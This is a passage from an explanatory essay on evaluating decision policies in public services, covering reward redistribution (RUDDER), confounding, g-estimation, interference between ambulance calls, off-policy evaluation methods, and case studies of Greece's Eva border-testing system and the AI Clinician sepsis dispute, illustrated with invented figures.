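Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each time the algorithm runs through the sequence, the effect of a late reward moves back by only one more step. With a learning rate of 0.1, no discounting and a single reward after ten steps, the estimate for the first state does not change until the tenth run, when it changes by one ten-billionth of the reward.

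*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct such errors grows exponentially with the delay. To address this, the method trains a neural network to predict the final return at every step, and rewards each action with the change in the prediction. Suppose (with invented figures) that the predicted chance of survival is 50% when the call-taker answers, 58% after the choice of ambulance and 63% after the choice of hospital, and that the patient lives. The first step gets 0.50, the ambulance choice 0.08 and the hospital choice 0.05. A correction of 0.37 at the end brings the total to 1. Because redistributing the reward leaves the total unchanged, the best policy stays the same.

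The researchers added RUDDER to a standard algorithm and compared the two versions on 52 Atari video games. The version with RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and finished with higher scores on 29, and it helped most where rewards came late. The researchers also warn that RUDDER can create spurious rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors, including one that divides the total reward equally among all the steps. An equal split may help an algorithm learn, but it doesn't show which step saved a patient.

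In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) distinguish an action's correlation with an outcome from its causal influence on that outcome. Action values measure the correlation, which is often enough to pick good actions. Causal influence would be more reliable when conditions change, but it is much harder to learn from experience. In a video game the difference rarely matters, because the algorithm chooses its moves from what is on the screen, and nothing hidden can affect both the move and the score. It can matter in ambulance records, because dispatchers may have acted on how the caller sounded, which can also be related to the patient's outcome but is missing from the records.

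### Defining the effect of a decision

Statisticians define the effect of a decision by comparing *potential outcomes*. Let $Y^1$ be a patient's outcome if an advanced crew went, and $Y^0$ the outcome if a basic crew went. The effect on that patient is $Y^1 - Y^0$, which nobody can observe because only one crew goes. An evaluator can only estimate an average effect by comparing groups of patients, and the comparison is fair only if the groups would have fared equally well with the same type of crew.

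In the following invented records, they would not have.

| | Advanced crews | Basic crews |
|---|---|---|
| Severe calls | 800 calls, 60% survive | 200 calls, 50% survive |
| Mild calls | 200 calls, 98% survive | 800 calls, 96% survive |
| All calls | 1,000 calls, 67.6% survive | 1,000 calls, 86.8% survive |

Advanced crews do better with severe patients and with mild ones, yet their overall survival rate is 19.2 points lower. The reason is that dispatchers sent them to most of the severe calls. Severity affected both the decision and the outcome, which is what statisticians mean by *confounding*. The evaluator can correct for it by giving both kinds of crew the same mix of patients. Half of the 2,000 calls were severe, so the two averages become

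$$0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 98\% = 79\%, \qquad 0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 96\% = 73\%$$

and advanced crews come out 6 points ahead.

A method like RUDDER would not fix this by itself. If its network had no data on how severe each call was, it would start from the overall survival rate of 77.2% and lower its prediction to 67.6% whenever an advanced crew set off. The algorithm would then penalize advanced crews by 9.6 percentage points for every call they took, and would learn to send fewer of them. Dividing the reward exactly according to these predictions would not help, because the predictions reflect which patients got which crew.

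The corrected figure depends on severity being the only difference that matters. If dispatchers also sent advanced crews to the worst of the severe calls, going by something in the caller's voice that nobody recorded, the true advantage is larger than 6 points. The surrogate index needs much the same condition in its trial, where a lottery guarantees it, but nothing guarantees it in ordinary records. With $A$ for the choice of crew and $L$ for the recorded features of the call, the condition is

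$$A \perp\!\!\!\perp Y^0 \mid L$$

*Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (Vansteelandt and Joffe, 2014) calls this assumption "empirically unverifiable". An evaluator can only argue that it holds and record more about each call.

Real comparisons of crews are harder to interpret than the invented one. *Advanced Life Support vs. Basic Life Support for Patients With Trauma* (Kondo, Fukuda and colleagues, 2021) pooled eight observational studies in which 20.9% of injured patients given advanced care died in hospital, against 16.1% of those given basic care. In two controlled but non-randomised trials, the figures were 16.2% and 13.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Kondo and colleagues suspect that the advanced group in the observational studies contained sicker patients. Their definition makes this likely, since they counted care as advanced only if it included a procedure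 such as intubation or a drip, which crews have more reason to attempt on sicker patients.

But confounding may not explain the whole gap. In the observational studies, advanced crews spent about a minute longer at the scene, and an injured patient may need surgery more than anything a crew can do by the road. So we can't assume that a fair comparison would favour advanced crews as it does in the invented table.

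### When one decision changes the next

Correcting for severity works because severity comes before the decision. But many services make repeated decisions about the same person or building, so the facts that guide a later decision are partly the result of an earlier one.

Vansteelandt and Joffe give the example of kidney dialysis patients, who are often anaemic. Doctors treat the anaemia with a drug, erythropoietin, and give higher doses to patients with lower blood counts. An analyst who ignores the blood count will find that high doses are associated with death, since sicker patients tend to be more anaemic. But earlier doses also affect the blood count, so comparing only patients with equal counts leaves out any benefit those doses had through raising the count. If some unrecorded illness affects both the blood count and survival, this comparison can also make an early dose appear to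 affect survival when it had no effect.

The permit case has the same structure if the office also decides, halfway through construction, whether to send an engineer to the site. In this invented example, the office randomly assigns each of 20,000 applications to a track, and full review leads to fewer sites with a visible fault by the halfway point.

| Per 10,000 buildings | Fast track | Full review |
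|---|---|---|
| Faulty site, engineer visits (4% develop a serious defect) | 2,400 sites, 96 defects | 800 sites, 32 defects |
| Faulty site, no visit (10%) | 600 sites, 60 defects | 200 sites, 20 defects |
| Sound site (2%) | 7,000 sites, 140 defects | 9,000 sites, 180 defects |
| Total | 296 defects | 232 defects |

An evaluator who compares sites in the same condition will find identical defect rates on both tracks and wrongly conclude that full review does nothing. Full review helps only by preventing faults from reaching the site, and the comparison removes that effect by holding site condition constant.

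The statistician James Robins developed a way round this, known as *g-estimation*, which starts from the last decision and works backwards. For the permit office it takes three steps:

1. Estimate the effect of the last decision among sites in the same condition. A visit to a faulty site lowers the risk from 10% to 4%, or by 6 points.
2. Remove that effect from the outcomes. Without visits, the fast track would have had $2{,}400 \times 6\% = 144$ more defects, and full review $800 \times 6\% = 48$ more. The totals become 440 and 280.
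3. Compare the two tracks on these adjusted totals. With no visits to follow, full review prevents 160 defects per 10,000 buildings.

With more stages, the evaluator repeats the first two steps until only the first decision is left. Lewis and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation*, call this peeling, and write the adjusted outcome for stage $t$ of $m$ as

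$$\bar{Y}_t = Y - \sum_{j=t+1}^{m} \psi_j A_j$$

where $A_j$ is the action at stage $j$ and $\psi_j$ is its effect on the final outcome. They also show why an evaluator cannot shorten the work by fitting one regression of the outcome on all the actions and the starting state. Chance events after the first action alter the next state, and the next state influences the next action, so the later actions carry traces of luck that also affects the outcome.

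### Peeling when the system was still learning

The records of a learning system pose a further difficulty, because the system changes its policy as results come in. Syrgkanis and Zhan (2023), in *Post Reinforcement Learning Inference*, adapt Robins's approach to such records. They define the effect of the action at stage $j$ by a *blip function*:

$$\gamma_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(A_{1:j},\, \pi_{j+1:L}) - Y(A_{1:j-1},\, 0,\, \pi_{j+1:L}) \;\middle|\; S_{1:j}, A_{1:j}\right]$$

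The first term is the outcome after the recorded actions up to stage $j$. The second is the same, except that a baseline action, written 0, replaces the action at stage $j$. In both, the policy under evaluation, $\pi$, makes every decision after stage $j$, through the final stage $L$. To estimate the value of $\pi$, the evaluator takes each recorded outcome, subtracts the effects of the system's actions, adds the effects of the actions $\pi$ would have taken, and averages the results.

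A learning system usually tries many alternatives at first and fewer later. Its early cases therefore hold more information about the effects than its late ones, and the usual confidence intervals can be wrong. Syrgkanis and Zhan weight the cases to correct for this imbalance. In their numerical tests, the usual intervals were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide, while the weighted ones contained the true value about as often as they should.

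The method rests on several assumptions, and a public service could break any of them:

- The recorded states contain everything that influenced both the actions and the final outcome. A remark on the telephone that changed the dispatcher's mind and never reached the log would violate this.
- The effect of each action follows a formula of known form, linear in features that the evaluator has chosen. *Valid post-selection inference for penalized G-estimation* (2025) likewise requires an accurate formula for the blip.
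- The system saved the propensity of each choice. Each version of a constantly changing policy may have made only one decision, so nobody could estimate the propensity afterwards.
- The system never stops trying alternatives. The more decisions each case involves, the more slowly its experimenting may fade. With ten decisions per case, the guarantee for the margins of error requires that after a million decisions the variation in its actions is still about a quarter of what it was at the start.
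- The cases are independent, so that a decision about one does not affect another.

In 2014, Vansteelandt and Joffe regretted that applied researchers so rarely used Robins's methods, which were then more than two decades old. An office with two decision stages and good records could use them by hand, as above, but an office with thirty stages would have to rely on a great deal of modelling.

### Credit for one decision and the value of a policy

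The permit figures also show that there may be no single answer to how much the review contributed. Suppose the office could send an engineer to every faulty site.

| Policy for 10,000 buildings | Serious defects |
|---|---|
| Fast track, no visits | 440 |
| Full review, no visits | 280 |
| Fast track, visits to all faulty sites | 260 |
| Full review, visits to all faulty sites | 220 |

Full review alone prevents 160 defects, and visits alone prevent 180. Together they prevent only 220, because they catch many of the same faults. An evaluator who counts the review first credits it with 160 of those 220, while one who counts it last credits it with 40. More data would not resolve this difference, because both figures are correct. The 160 is the effect of review without visits, and the 40 is the effect of adding review to visits.

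The policy values in the table don't have this ambiguity, and they are all an office needs to choose between whole policies. Credit for single decisions is useful when the office wants to change one part of a policy. If it already visits every faulty site and is considering dropping full review, the relevant figure is 40.

Scarce resources are another reason to distinguish the two. In the ambulance records, advanced crews raised survival by an average of 6 percentage points, but the city cannot achieve that gain if it has enough advanced crews for only half its calls. It could send them to all 1,000 severe calls, where they add 10 points, and leave the mild calls to basic crews. Then 1,560 of the 2,000 patients would survive instead of 1,544, a gain of 16 lives, or 0.8 points.

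### When one call affects another

So far we have assumed that each patient's outcome depends only on the crew that went to that patient. This is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, which *Generalized G-estimation and Model Selection* (2017) lists as one of the two standard assumptions of g-estimation. Ambulance dispatch violates this assumption because a crew on its way to one patient is not available to the next. Statisticians call it *interference* when the decision in one case affects the outcome of another.

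Suppose two calls come in a few minutes apart, and the system must choose a unit for the first call before the second comes in.

| | First patient waits | Second patient waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the nearest unit | 6 minutes | 14 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Send another unit | 8 minutes | 7 minutes | 15 minutes |

An evaluator who scores each call separately will prefer the nearest unit for the first call, because it arrives in 6 minutes rather than 8. The 14-minute wait then counts against whoever handled the second call, even though no better unit was available. In potential-outcomes notation, the second patient's outcome is $Y_2(a_1, a_2)$, but scoring each call separately leaves out $a_1$ and treats the outcome as $Y_2(a_2)$.

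Sending the nearest available unit is a serious baseline for comparison. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as the most popular rule in the literature among policies that ignore how a dispatch affects later calls. *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites work by Jagtenberg and co-authors in which a policy that looked ahead reduced the share of late arrivals by 18%. However, *Operation of an ambulance fleet under uncertainty* (2022) reports that a simpler rule from the same researchers produced far fewer late arrivals in simulation but a much longer average response time. Counts of late arrivals cannot show whether that trade-off saves lives, because the answer depends on how much each minute matters to different patients.

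Here the first kind of credit assignment helps. If the reward covers the whole fleet, the return from the first choice includes the second patient's wait, and a system that spreads rewards correctly will learn to hold the nearest unit back. The evaluator also needs to count effects across the fleet, and can do so by treating the whole city for a whole day as one case. This makes estimates much less precise, because a year with 200 calls a day then yields 365 cases instead of 73,000. Field trials can do the same by switching the entire city between policies.

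Permits interfere with each other more slowly, through the examiners' workload. If a policy reviews more applications, examiners may rush every review, including those for applicants whom both policies would have treated the same way.

### Staff who overrule the system

In most services, the system recommends and a person decides, so the log has to record the recommendation and the action separately. Otherwise the algorithm may credit the outcome to an action that nobody took. Suppose the system recommends a basic crew, the dispatcher hears the patient struggling for breath and sends an advanced one, and the patient lives. If the algorithm treats the recommendation as the action taken, it will count this as a success for basic crews.

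Comparing cases where staff followed the system's advice with cases where they overruled it does not show whether overruling it helped. Dispatchers overrule the system when something worries them, so the overruled cases will tend to involve sicker patients, and the overrides may look harmful even if they save lives.

A fairer comparison uses every case according to what the screen showed. Suppose the screen recommends an advanced crew for 1,000 calls picked by chance and a basic crew for 1,000 others (all invented). Dispatchers send an advanced crew to 800 of the first group and 300 of the second, and survival is 78% and 75.5%. The effect of the advice is 2.5 percentage points. It changed the crew in half the calls, so among those calls the effect of the crew itself is

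$$\frac{78\% - 75.5\%}{80\% - 30\%} = 5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The second figure is valid only if the advice affects survival solely through the choice of crew and no dispatcher does the opposite of whatever the screen shows.

A city deciding whether to keep the software should use the 2.5-point figure, because its dispatchers will continue to overrule the software. The 5-point figure is more useful for deciding whether to train more advanced crews, though it applies only to the kind of call where the advice changed the dispatcher's decision. The 2.5-point figure can also change if dispatchers come to trust the software and stop overruling it, since the city would then in effect be running a different policy.

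### Other programmes at work on the same people

Suppose the city introduces its dispatch policy in some districts in the same year as it teaches thousands of residents to give chest compressions. Survival rises by 1.5 points in those districts and by 1 point in districts that kept the old policy. If the training reached all districts equally, the policy accounts for only 0.5 points of the rise. If the city ran its classes mainly where it introduced the policy, the training is a confounder, and comparing districts cannot separate its effect from the policy's.

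Some programmes respond to the decision itself. An insurer might inspect fast-tracked buildings more often because it trusts them less, and so prevent some of their defects. If 4% of these buildings would develop a serious defect without the insurer and 3.2% do with it, compared with 3% of fully reviewed buildings, the fast track raises the rate of serious defects by 0.2 percentage points rather than 1. The 0.2-point increase is the right estimate for a city where the insurer keeps inspecting, but a city that copies the policy without such an insurer should expect the 1-point increase.

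### Which problems longer follow-up cures

Waiting helps when results have not yet appeared, as with buildings too new to show their defects. It can also reveal effects that a decision has through later events. An evaluator who follows the fleet to the end of the shift will see the second patient's 14-minute wait, but this helps only if the evaluator attributes the wait to the first choice.

Longer follow-up does not remove confounding. If the city followed its 2,000 patients for a year instead of 30 days, the advanced crews would still have had the sicker ones. More data would not remove it either. Increasing the number of calls from 2,000 to 200,000 would only narrow the margin of error around the uncorrected gap of 19.2 points, from about 3.6 points to about 0.4 points. Nobody can learn just by waiting what would have happened if a dispatcher had not overruled the system, or how to divide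 the credit between a review and a site visit that catch the same fault.

Long follow-up can make attribution harder. In ten years a building may go through renovations, a change of owner and several inspections, some of them prompted by its condition. Each is another decision or programme whose effects have to be separated from those of the original decision. The permit office can avoid much of this problem by assigning some applications to a track at random in 2028. The two groups will then be alike at the start, so if they differ in 2041, the office can attribute the difference to the track and everything that followed from it.

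## Estimating a new policy's results from past records

An office that already has ten-year records can estimate how a new policy would have done on old applications, without waiting for the results of a lottery. This is *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a new policy's value from records made under another policy, called the *logging policy*.

Suppose the office has complete ten-year results for 10,000 applications (all the permit and dispatch figures in this section are invented). The logging policy assigned applications to tracks at random, sending 90% of house extensions and 20% of large buildings to the fast track.

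| | Fast track | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| House extensions | 4,500 buildings, 90 defects (2%) | 500 buildings, 5 defects (1%) |
| Large buildings | 1,000 buildings, 80 defects (8%) | 4,000 buildings, 160 defects (4%) |

The total is 335 defects. The office is considering a policy that would fast-track every extension and review every large building. It has never used that policy, but in 8,500 of the records the old policy happened to make the same choice the new one would have made.

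### Weighting, modelling and combining the two

*Importance weighting* uses the matching records and gives more weight to choices that the old policy rarely made:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{weight}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i Y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ describes case $i$, $a_i$ is the recorded action and $Y_i$ is the outcome. The denominator is the propensity. The numerator is 1 if the new policy would make the recorded choice, 0 if it would not, and between 0 and 1 if it also leaves that choice to chance.

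Each fast-tracked extension counts as 1/0.9 buildings and each reviewed large building as 1/0.8. The estimate is therefore $90/0.9 + 160/0.8 = 300$ defects, or 35 fewer than under the old policy, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 54 fewer.

A common variant, *self-normalised* weighting, divides by the sum of the weights instead of $n$. This adds a bias that shrinks as records accumulate, but it keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded outcomes, whereas plain weighting can give an estimated survival rate above 100%.

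The *direct method* fits a model $\hat{q}(x,a)$ that predicts the outcome of each kind of case under each action, and then averages the predictions for the actions that the new policy would choose:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x_i)\,\hat{q}(x_i,a)$$

This method needs no propensities, and its results usually vary less, but their accuracy depends on the model's. A crude model that used the track but not the type of building would predict defects in 3.1% of fast-tracked buildings and 3.7% of reviewed ones. The estimate would be 338 defects, and the office would wrongly conclude that the new policy was no improvement.

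The doubly robust estimator mentioned earlier starts with the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \hat{V}_{\text{model}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(Y_i - \hat{q}(x_i,a_i)\big)$$

With the crude model, the doubly robust estimator starts at 338 defects, and the correction subtracts 38 to give 300. If the office had lost its record of the propensities and guessed 50% for every choice, weighting alone would give 500 defects. The doubly robust estimator would still give 300 with a good model, but 266 with the crude one.

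| Method | What the records must contain | When it is right on average | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Case features, actions, outcomes and propensities | The propensities are right | Erratic when some weights are large |
| Direct method | Case features, actions and outcomes | The model is right | A wrong model gives a precise but wrong answer |
| Doubly robust | The same as for weighting | Either the propensities or the model is right | Still erratic when weights are large and the model is poor |

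All three also require *overlap*, meaning that the logging policy sometimes took the actions the new policy would take. They assume no unrecorded confounding.

### How much information the weighted records hold

When a few records have large weights, the estimate depends mostly on those few. The *effective sample size* expresses this as the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

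$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size for the new permit policy is about 8,470, close to the full 10,000 records. For a policy that reviews every application, 4,500 records match, but the effective sample size is only about 1,780 because each of the 500 reviewed extensions counts as ten records. One more defect among those extensions would add ten defects to the estimate.

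### Ten choices in a row

Many services make a series of decisions about the same case. The weight of such a record is the product of the weights at each step:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{it} \mid h_{it})}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_{it} \mid h_{it})}$$

where $h_{it}$ is everything recorded about case $i$ before decision $t$. Suppose staff chose between two actions at even odds, and the new policy fixes ten choices in a row. The chance that a record matches all ten is $(1/2)^{10}$, or one in 1,024, so 100,000 records leave about 98. If the outcome is survival and about 90% of patients survive, the margin of error with 98 records is 6 percentage points either way, compared with 0.2 points for the full 100,000. With twenty choices, only one record in about a million would match, and the evaluator would probably have none.

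The loss is much smaller if the two policies mostly agree. If staff already made the new policy's choice 90% of the time at each step, about 34,900 of the 100,000 records would match the new policy at all ten steps.

Ambulance dispatch policies are particularly hard to evaluate from past records. If the evaluator treats a day of 200 calls as one case to allow for interference between calls, and the two policies agree on 95% of calls, they will agree on every call in a day only about once in 78 years.

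Evaluators can cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate less variable but adds some bias. They can also weight each reward only by the decisions made before it, but this does not help when the only reward comes after the last decision.

A more substantial remedy is to extend the direct method to a *value model*, which predicts action values:

$$q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{new}}(a' \mid s')\,q(s',a') \,\Big|\, s,a\Big]$$

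Here $R$ is the immediate reward, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The evaluator fits the model for the last decision first and works backwards. Each step then needs records that match on one choice instead of ten, so half of them remain useful at every step. This requires the state to include everything about the past that affects the future. Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) note in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* that efficient methods exist when the records meet this condition. Without it, they say, the variance of general-purpose methods, including doubly robust ones, usually grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

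### When the agency always followed a fixed rule

Suppose the office has always sent buildings above six storeys to full review, and a new policy would fast-track 500 of them a year. The old records include no fast-tracked buildings of that height, so they are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 500 serious defects in those 500 buildings. Collecting another 100,000 records under the same rule would not narrow that range. The council's limit is ten more serious defects than at present, so the records cannot establish whether the new policy would stay within it.

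Software may still produce an estimate when some cases have no possible match in the records. A fitted model will extrapolate from low buildings to tall ones, and self-normalised weighting will leave out the tall buildings and give the average for the rest. Before normalisation, the weights should average about 1 over all cases, so a lower average is a warning sign. If 5% of cases have no possible match, the average will be about 0.95.

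The office can limit its claim to buildings of up to six storeys, or ask engineers to justify a narrower range for the tall ones. It can also compare six-storey buildings with seven-storey ones, but that reveals little about a thirty-storey tower. It can get direct evidence only by fast-tracking a few tall buildings at random, if the law and the engineers allow it, and waiting for the outcomes.

Partial overlap is more common. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that medical records cover only some combinations of patient condition and treatment, and weighting becomes erratic when the old and new policies have little in common.

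### Testing travellers at the Greek border

Greece's border-testing system, Eva, produced unusually good records for this kind of evaluation. When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it could test only about one in six arriving households for COVID-19. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes how Eva used a bandit algorithm to allocate the tests at 40 points of entry from 6 August until the tourist season ended around 1 November.

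Travellers gave their country, region, age and gender on a form at least 24 hours before arrival. Eva grouped them, mostly by country, and estimated each group's infection rate from the latest two weeks of test results. It then set the number of tests for each group at each port and picked travellers within each group at random.

Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that Eva had to allocate each day's roughly 5,400 tests in advance because remote ports lacked reliable internet. Laboratories then took 24 to 48 hours to return results. An ordinary bandit algorithm is designed to receive a result after every choice. Here, its scores would not have changed during the day, so it would have kept picking the same group.

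The designers solved this by updating the algorithm's certainty before the results came in. Eva represented its knowledge of a group by two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which work like counts of positive and negative tests, and estimated the infection rate as $\hat{p} = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Each time it allocated a test, it added the expected result:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \hat{p}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + (1-\hat{p})$$

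If a group starts with counts of 2 positive and 998 negative tests, its estimated infection rate is 0.2%. After 500 more tests are allocated to it, the counts become 3 and 1,497, so the estimate is still 0.2% but less uncertain. There is then less reason to explore that group, and Eva can allocate later tests to groups whose rates are less certain. For most of the season, about 40% of tests went to travellers whom a system seeking only the highest estimated infection rates would have skipped.

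This exploration and the random selection within groups made the evaluation possible. To estimate how many infections another policy would have found, Bastani and colleagues took each country on each day and calculated

$$\text{infections found by alternative} = \frac{\text{chance of a test under alternative}}{\text{chance of a test under Eva}} \times \text{infections found by Eva}$$

If Eva tested 40% of arrivals from a country and found 8 infections, a policy that tested 10% of them would have found about 2 (invented figures). None of the alternative policies learned from earlier test results, so the researchers could treat each day separately and did not have to multiply weights over the season. Evaluating another learning system would have been much harder, because the results of different tests in August would have changed its choices in September.

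The table shows the estimated number of infections each alternative found as a percentage of the number Eva found, with standard deviations. The last three policies tested travellers in proportion to public statistics for their country, and their figures are for the same number of tests.

| Alternative policy | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% ± 8.7 | 73.4% ± 11.0 |
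| By cases per person | 69.0% ± 9.4 | 91.5% ± 11.7 |
| By deaths per person | 72.7% ± 10.6 | 88.8% ± 10.5 |
| By share of tests positive | 79.7% ± 9.3 | 87.1% ± 10.4 |

In the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as the three policies based on public statistics. The advantage shrank in October, when fewer people travelled and Greece could test 31% of them instead of 18%. The gaps between Eva and those three policies were then small enough to be due to chance.

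Confounding is a minor concern here because border agents chose only 0.6% of arrivals for testing at their own discretion, and the researchers excluded those arrivals. They also dropped the most extreme 2.5% of weights from both sides of the comparison. This is common practice, but it removes the groups that Eva tested least relative to the alternative, where the alternative might have done better. The researchers compared Eva with fairly simple uses of the public statistics. Bastani and colleagues tried to predict high-risk countries from those statistics with more complex models and did little better than guessing, so a much stronger alternative of this kind is less likely.

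### What Eva's count leaves out

Eva's outcome measure was the number of asymptomatic infected travellers the tests identified. This number was available within two days, but Greece was testing to limit illness and death in the country, and the evaluation measured neither.

The count treats all infections alike, although a traveller heading for a crowded resort might infect more people than one going to an empty house. It also leaves out what travellers did while waiting for their results. According to *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*, Greece recommended that tested travellers isolate at their destination until their results arrived. An infected traveller who ignored this advice could have infected others and would still count as a success for the system.

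The count understates Eva's value in another respect. Greece also used Eva's estimates of infection rates by country to decide which countries' travellers needed a negative test before departure, and the main comparison holds those decisions fixed. In a separate analysis, Bastani and colleagues estimate that early decisions of this kind kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of those Eva identified. Requiring a test also cut non-essential travel from the affected countries by about 39%, a drawback that counts of infections do not include.

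Identifying more infected travellers probably reduced transmission, but the evaluation cannot show by how much because it lacked data on what happened after travellers left the port.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Unlike Eva, the AI Clinician had data on a late outcome, but its records were much weaker. Komorowski and co-authors introduced it in *Nature Medicine* in 2018 as a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours it recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from intensive-care records, with survival at 90 days as its reward, and its developers evaluated it on past patients using self-normalised weighting.

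Critics led by Jeter soon challenged the result. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) sets out their objections and replies to them. The critics' most damaging objection came from using the evaluation method on a policy of giving no drugs to anyone, which usually scored higher than the doctors.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients, 300 are mildly ill, receive no drugs and have a 5% death rate. The other 700 are severely ill, receive drugs and have a 25% death rate. The overall death rate under the doctors' decisions is 19%. Only the 300 mild cases match a no-drug policy, so self-normalised weighting estimates that policy's death rate at 5%, but the policy would leave the 700 severely ill patients untreated. Self-normalising hides the fact that the weights average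 0.3 instead of 1.

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug score came from the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, because it recommended higher doses of vasopressors than doctors gave on average. This rebuts the claim that the system had only learned to withhold treatment. But the evaluation depended on the patients whose treatment matched the system's advice being as sick as the rest, and the higher doses don't show that they were.

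They also argued that doctors' past decisions overlapped enough with the model's recommendations, since more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action in 513 of the model's 750 patient states. But this covers single decisions, and the average record had about 14. Even if doctors had followed the recommendation half the time, only one patient in 16,384 would have received the recommended action at all 14 steps.

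The reply also addressed the model of how patients' conditions change. When the researchers used it to simulate the doctors' own policy, it predicted a death rate of 22.47%, compared with the actual rate of 22.5%. This check is useful, but it tests the model on the treatments doctors usually gave, and the dispute was about treatments they gave less often.

On other points the developers had the better argument. Jeter and co-authors used their own model on 5,366 patients, all of whom received both treatments, so they did not directly test the AI Clinician. Jeter's group also wanted more attention to blood pressure, which responds quickly to treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments aimed at improving such short-term measures had sometimes worsened long-term survival in trials. They accepted that four-hour steps were coarse, and said the system was a proof of concept that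 needed testing on new patients before any clinical use.

Other studies had the same evaluation problem. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) had already tested four weighting methods, two of them doubly robust, and found all four unreliable on sepsis records. A later sepsis study, *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, repeated the warning about no-treatment policies and added that doctors' true probabilities of choosing each treatment are unknown. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) still called evaluation a severe challenge and proposed another method.

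*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses patient records held back from training to estimate how much better AI-recommended treatments would have done than the original doctors' choices. It also studies how physicians respond to the advice, judging their decisions by experts' ratings of the possible treatments. These ratings do not depend on which treatments past patients received, but experts can be wrong about what saves lives.

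### Records from a system that was still learning

If the logging policy kept learning as it ran, its earlier results influenced which data it collected next, and this can bias even a simple average.

Suppose an action succeeds half the time. A system tries it once, drops it for good if the result is bad, and tries it once more if the result is good. If many offices ran this system, half would record a success rate of 0%, a quarter would record 50% and a quarter 100%. These rates average 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%. The average is too low because the system never collects the data that would correct early bad luck, while early good luck leads to another trial, which tends to bring the rate back down.

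Evaluators can remove this bias if they know the propensities, meaning the probabilities with which the system chose each action, and if the system always keeps some chance of trying each action. If it makes the second attempt with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure, the mean of the offices' plain averages is still only 40%. If evaluators instead divide each second result by its propensity, count missing results as zero and average the two attempts, they get 50% on average, though the estimates vary widely when a propensity is 0.1.

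Changing conditions cause a different error. Suppose survival under either of two dispatch rules is 80% in winter and 90% in summer. The system splits the winter calls evenly, and rule A does slightly better by chance, so the system gives it 90% of the summer calls. If the seasons have equal numbers of calls, A's expected average is 86.4% and B's is 81.7%, only because a larger share of A's calls came in summer. Comparing the rules within each season removes the difference, much as the Greek researchers compared policies day by day.

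The margins of error also need correcting when a system experiments less over time. The case weights of Syrgkanis and Zhan, described earlier, do this. Existing methods for learning systems assumed steady conditions and fading exploration, so Bastani and colleagues could not use them for Eva. They instead calculated a cautious upper limit on the variance.

### Asking only about small changes

An evaluator can avoid much of the difficulty with long sequences by estimating only what would happen if the service changed its present practice slightly. If a policy changes each of ten choices with a probability of 1%, it changes two or more in only about 0.4% of cases. The evaluator can therefore estimate the effect of changing one choice at a time and add up the results. If each recorded choice was made at even odds, each weight is then 2, instead of 1,024 for all ten choices together.

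Qiu and colleagues describe a system at Uber, called Chronos LTV, that uses this approach to estimate how late food deliveries affect customers' later spending. Late deliveries aren't something Uber chooses, but the method treats them like actions. The quantity it estimates is the *marginal policy effect*, the rate at which the average outcome changes as late deliveries become slightly more common:

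$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i,t}\left(\frac{D_{it}}{\hat{\pi}(X_{it})} - \frac{1-D_{it}}{1-\hat{\pi}(X_{it})}\right)\sum_{s=t}^{t+K} Y_{is}$$

The sum covers $n$ customers over $T$ days, counting only days with an order. $D_{it}$ is 1 if the order was late, $\hat{\pi}(X_{it})$ is the estimated chance of lateness given the order's features, and the last sum is the customer's value over the next $K$ days. Each order has a single weight, no matter how many orders follow it.

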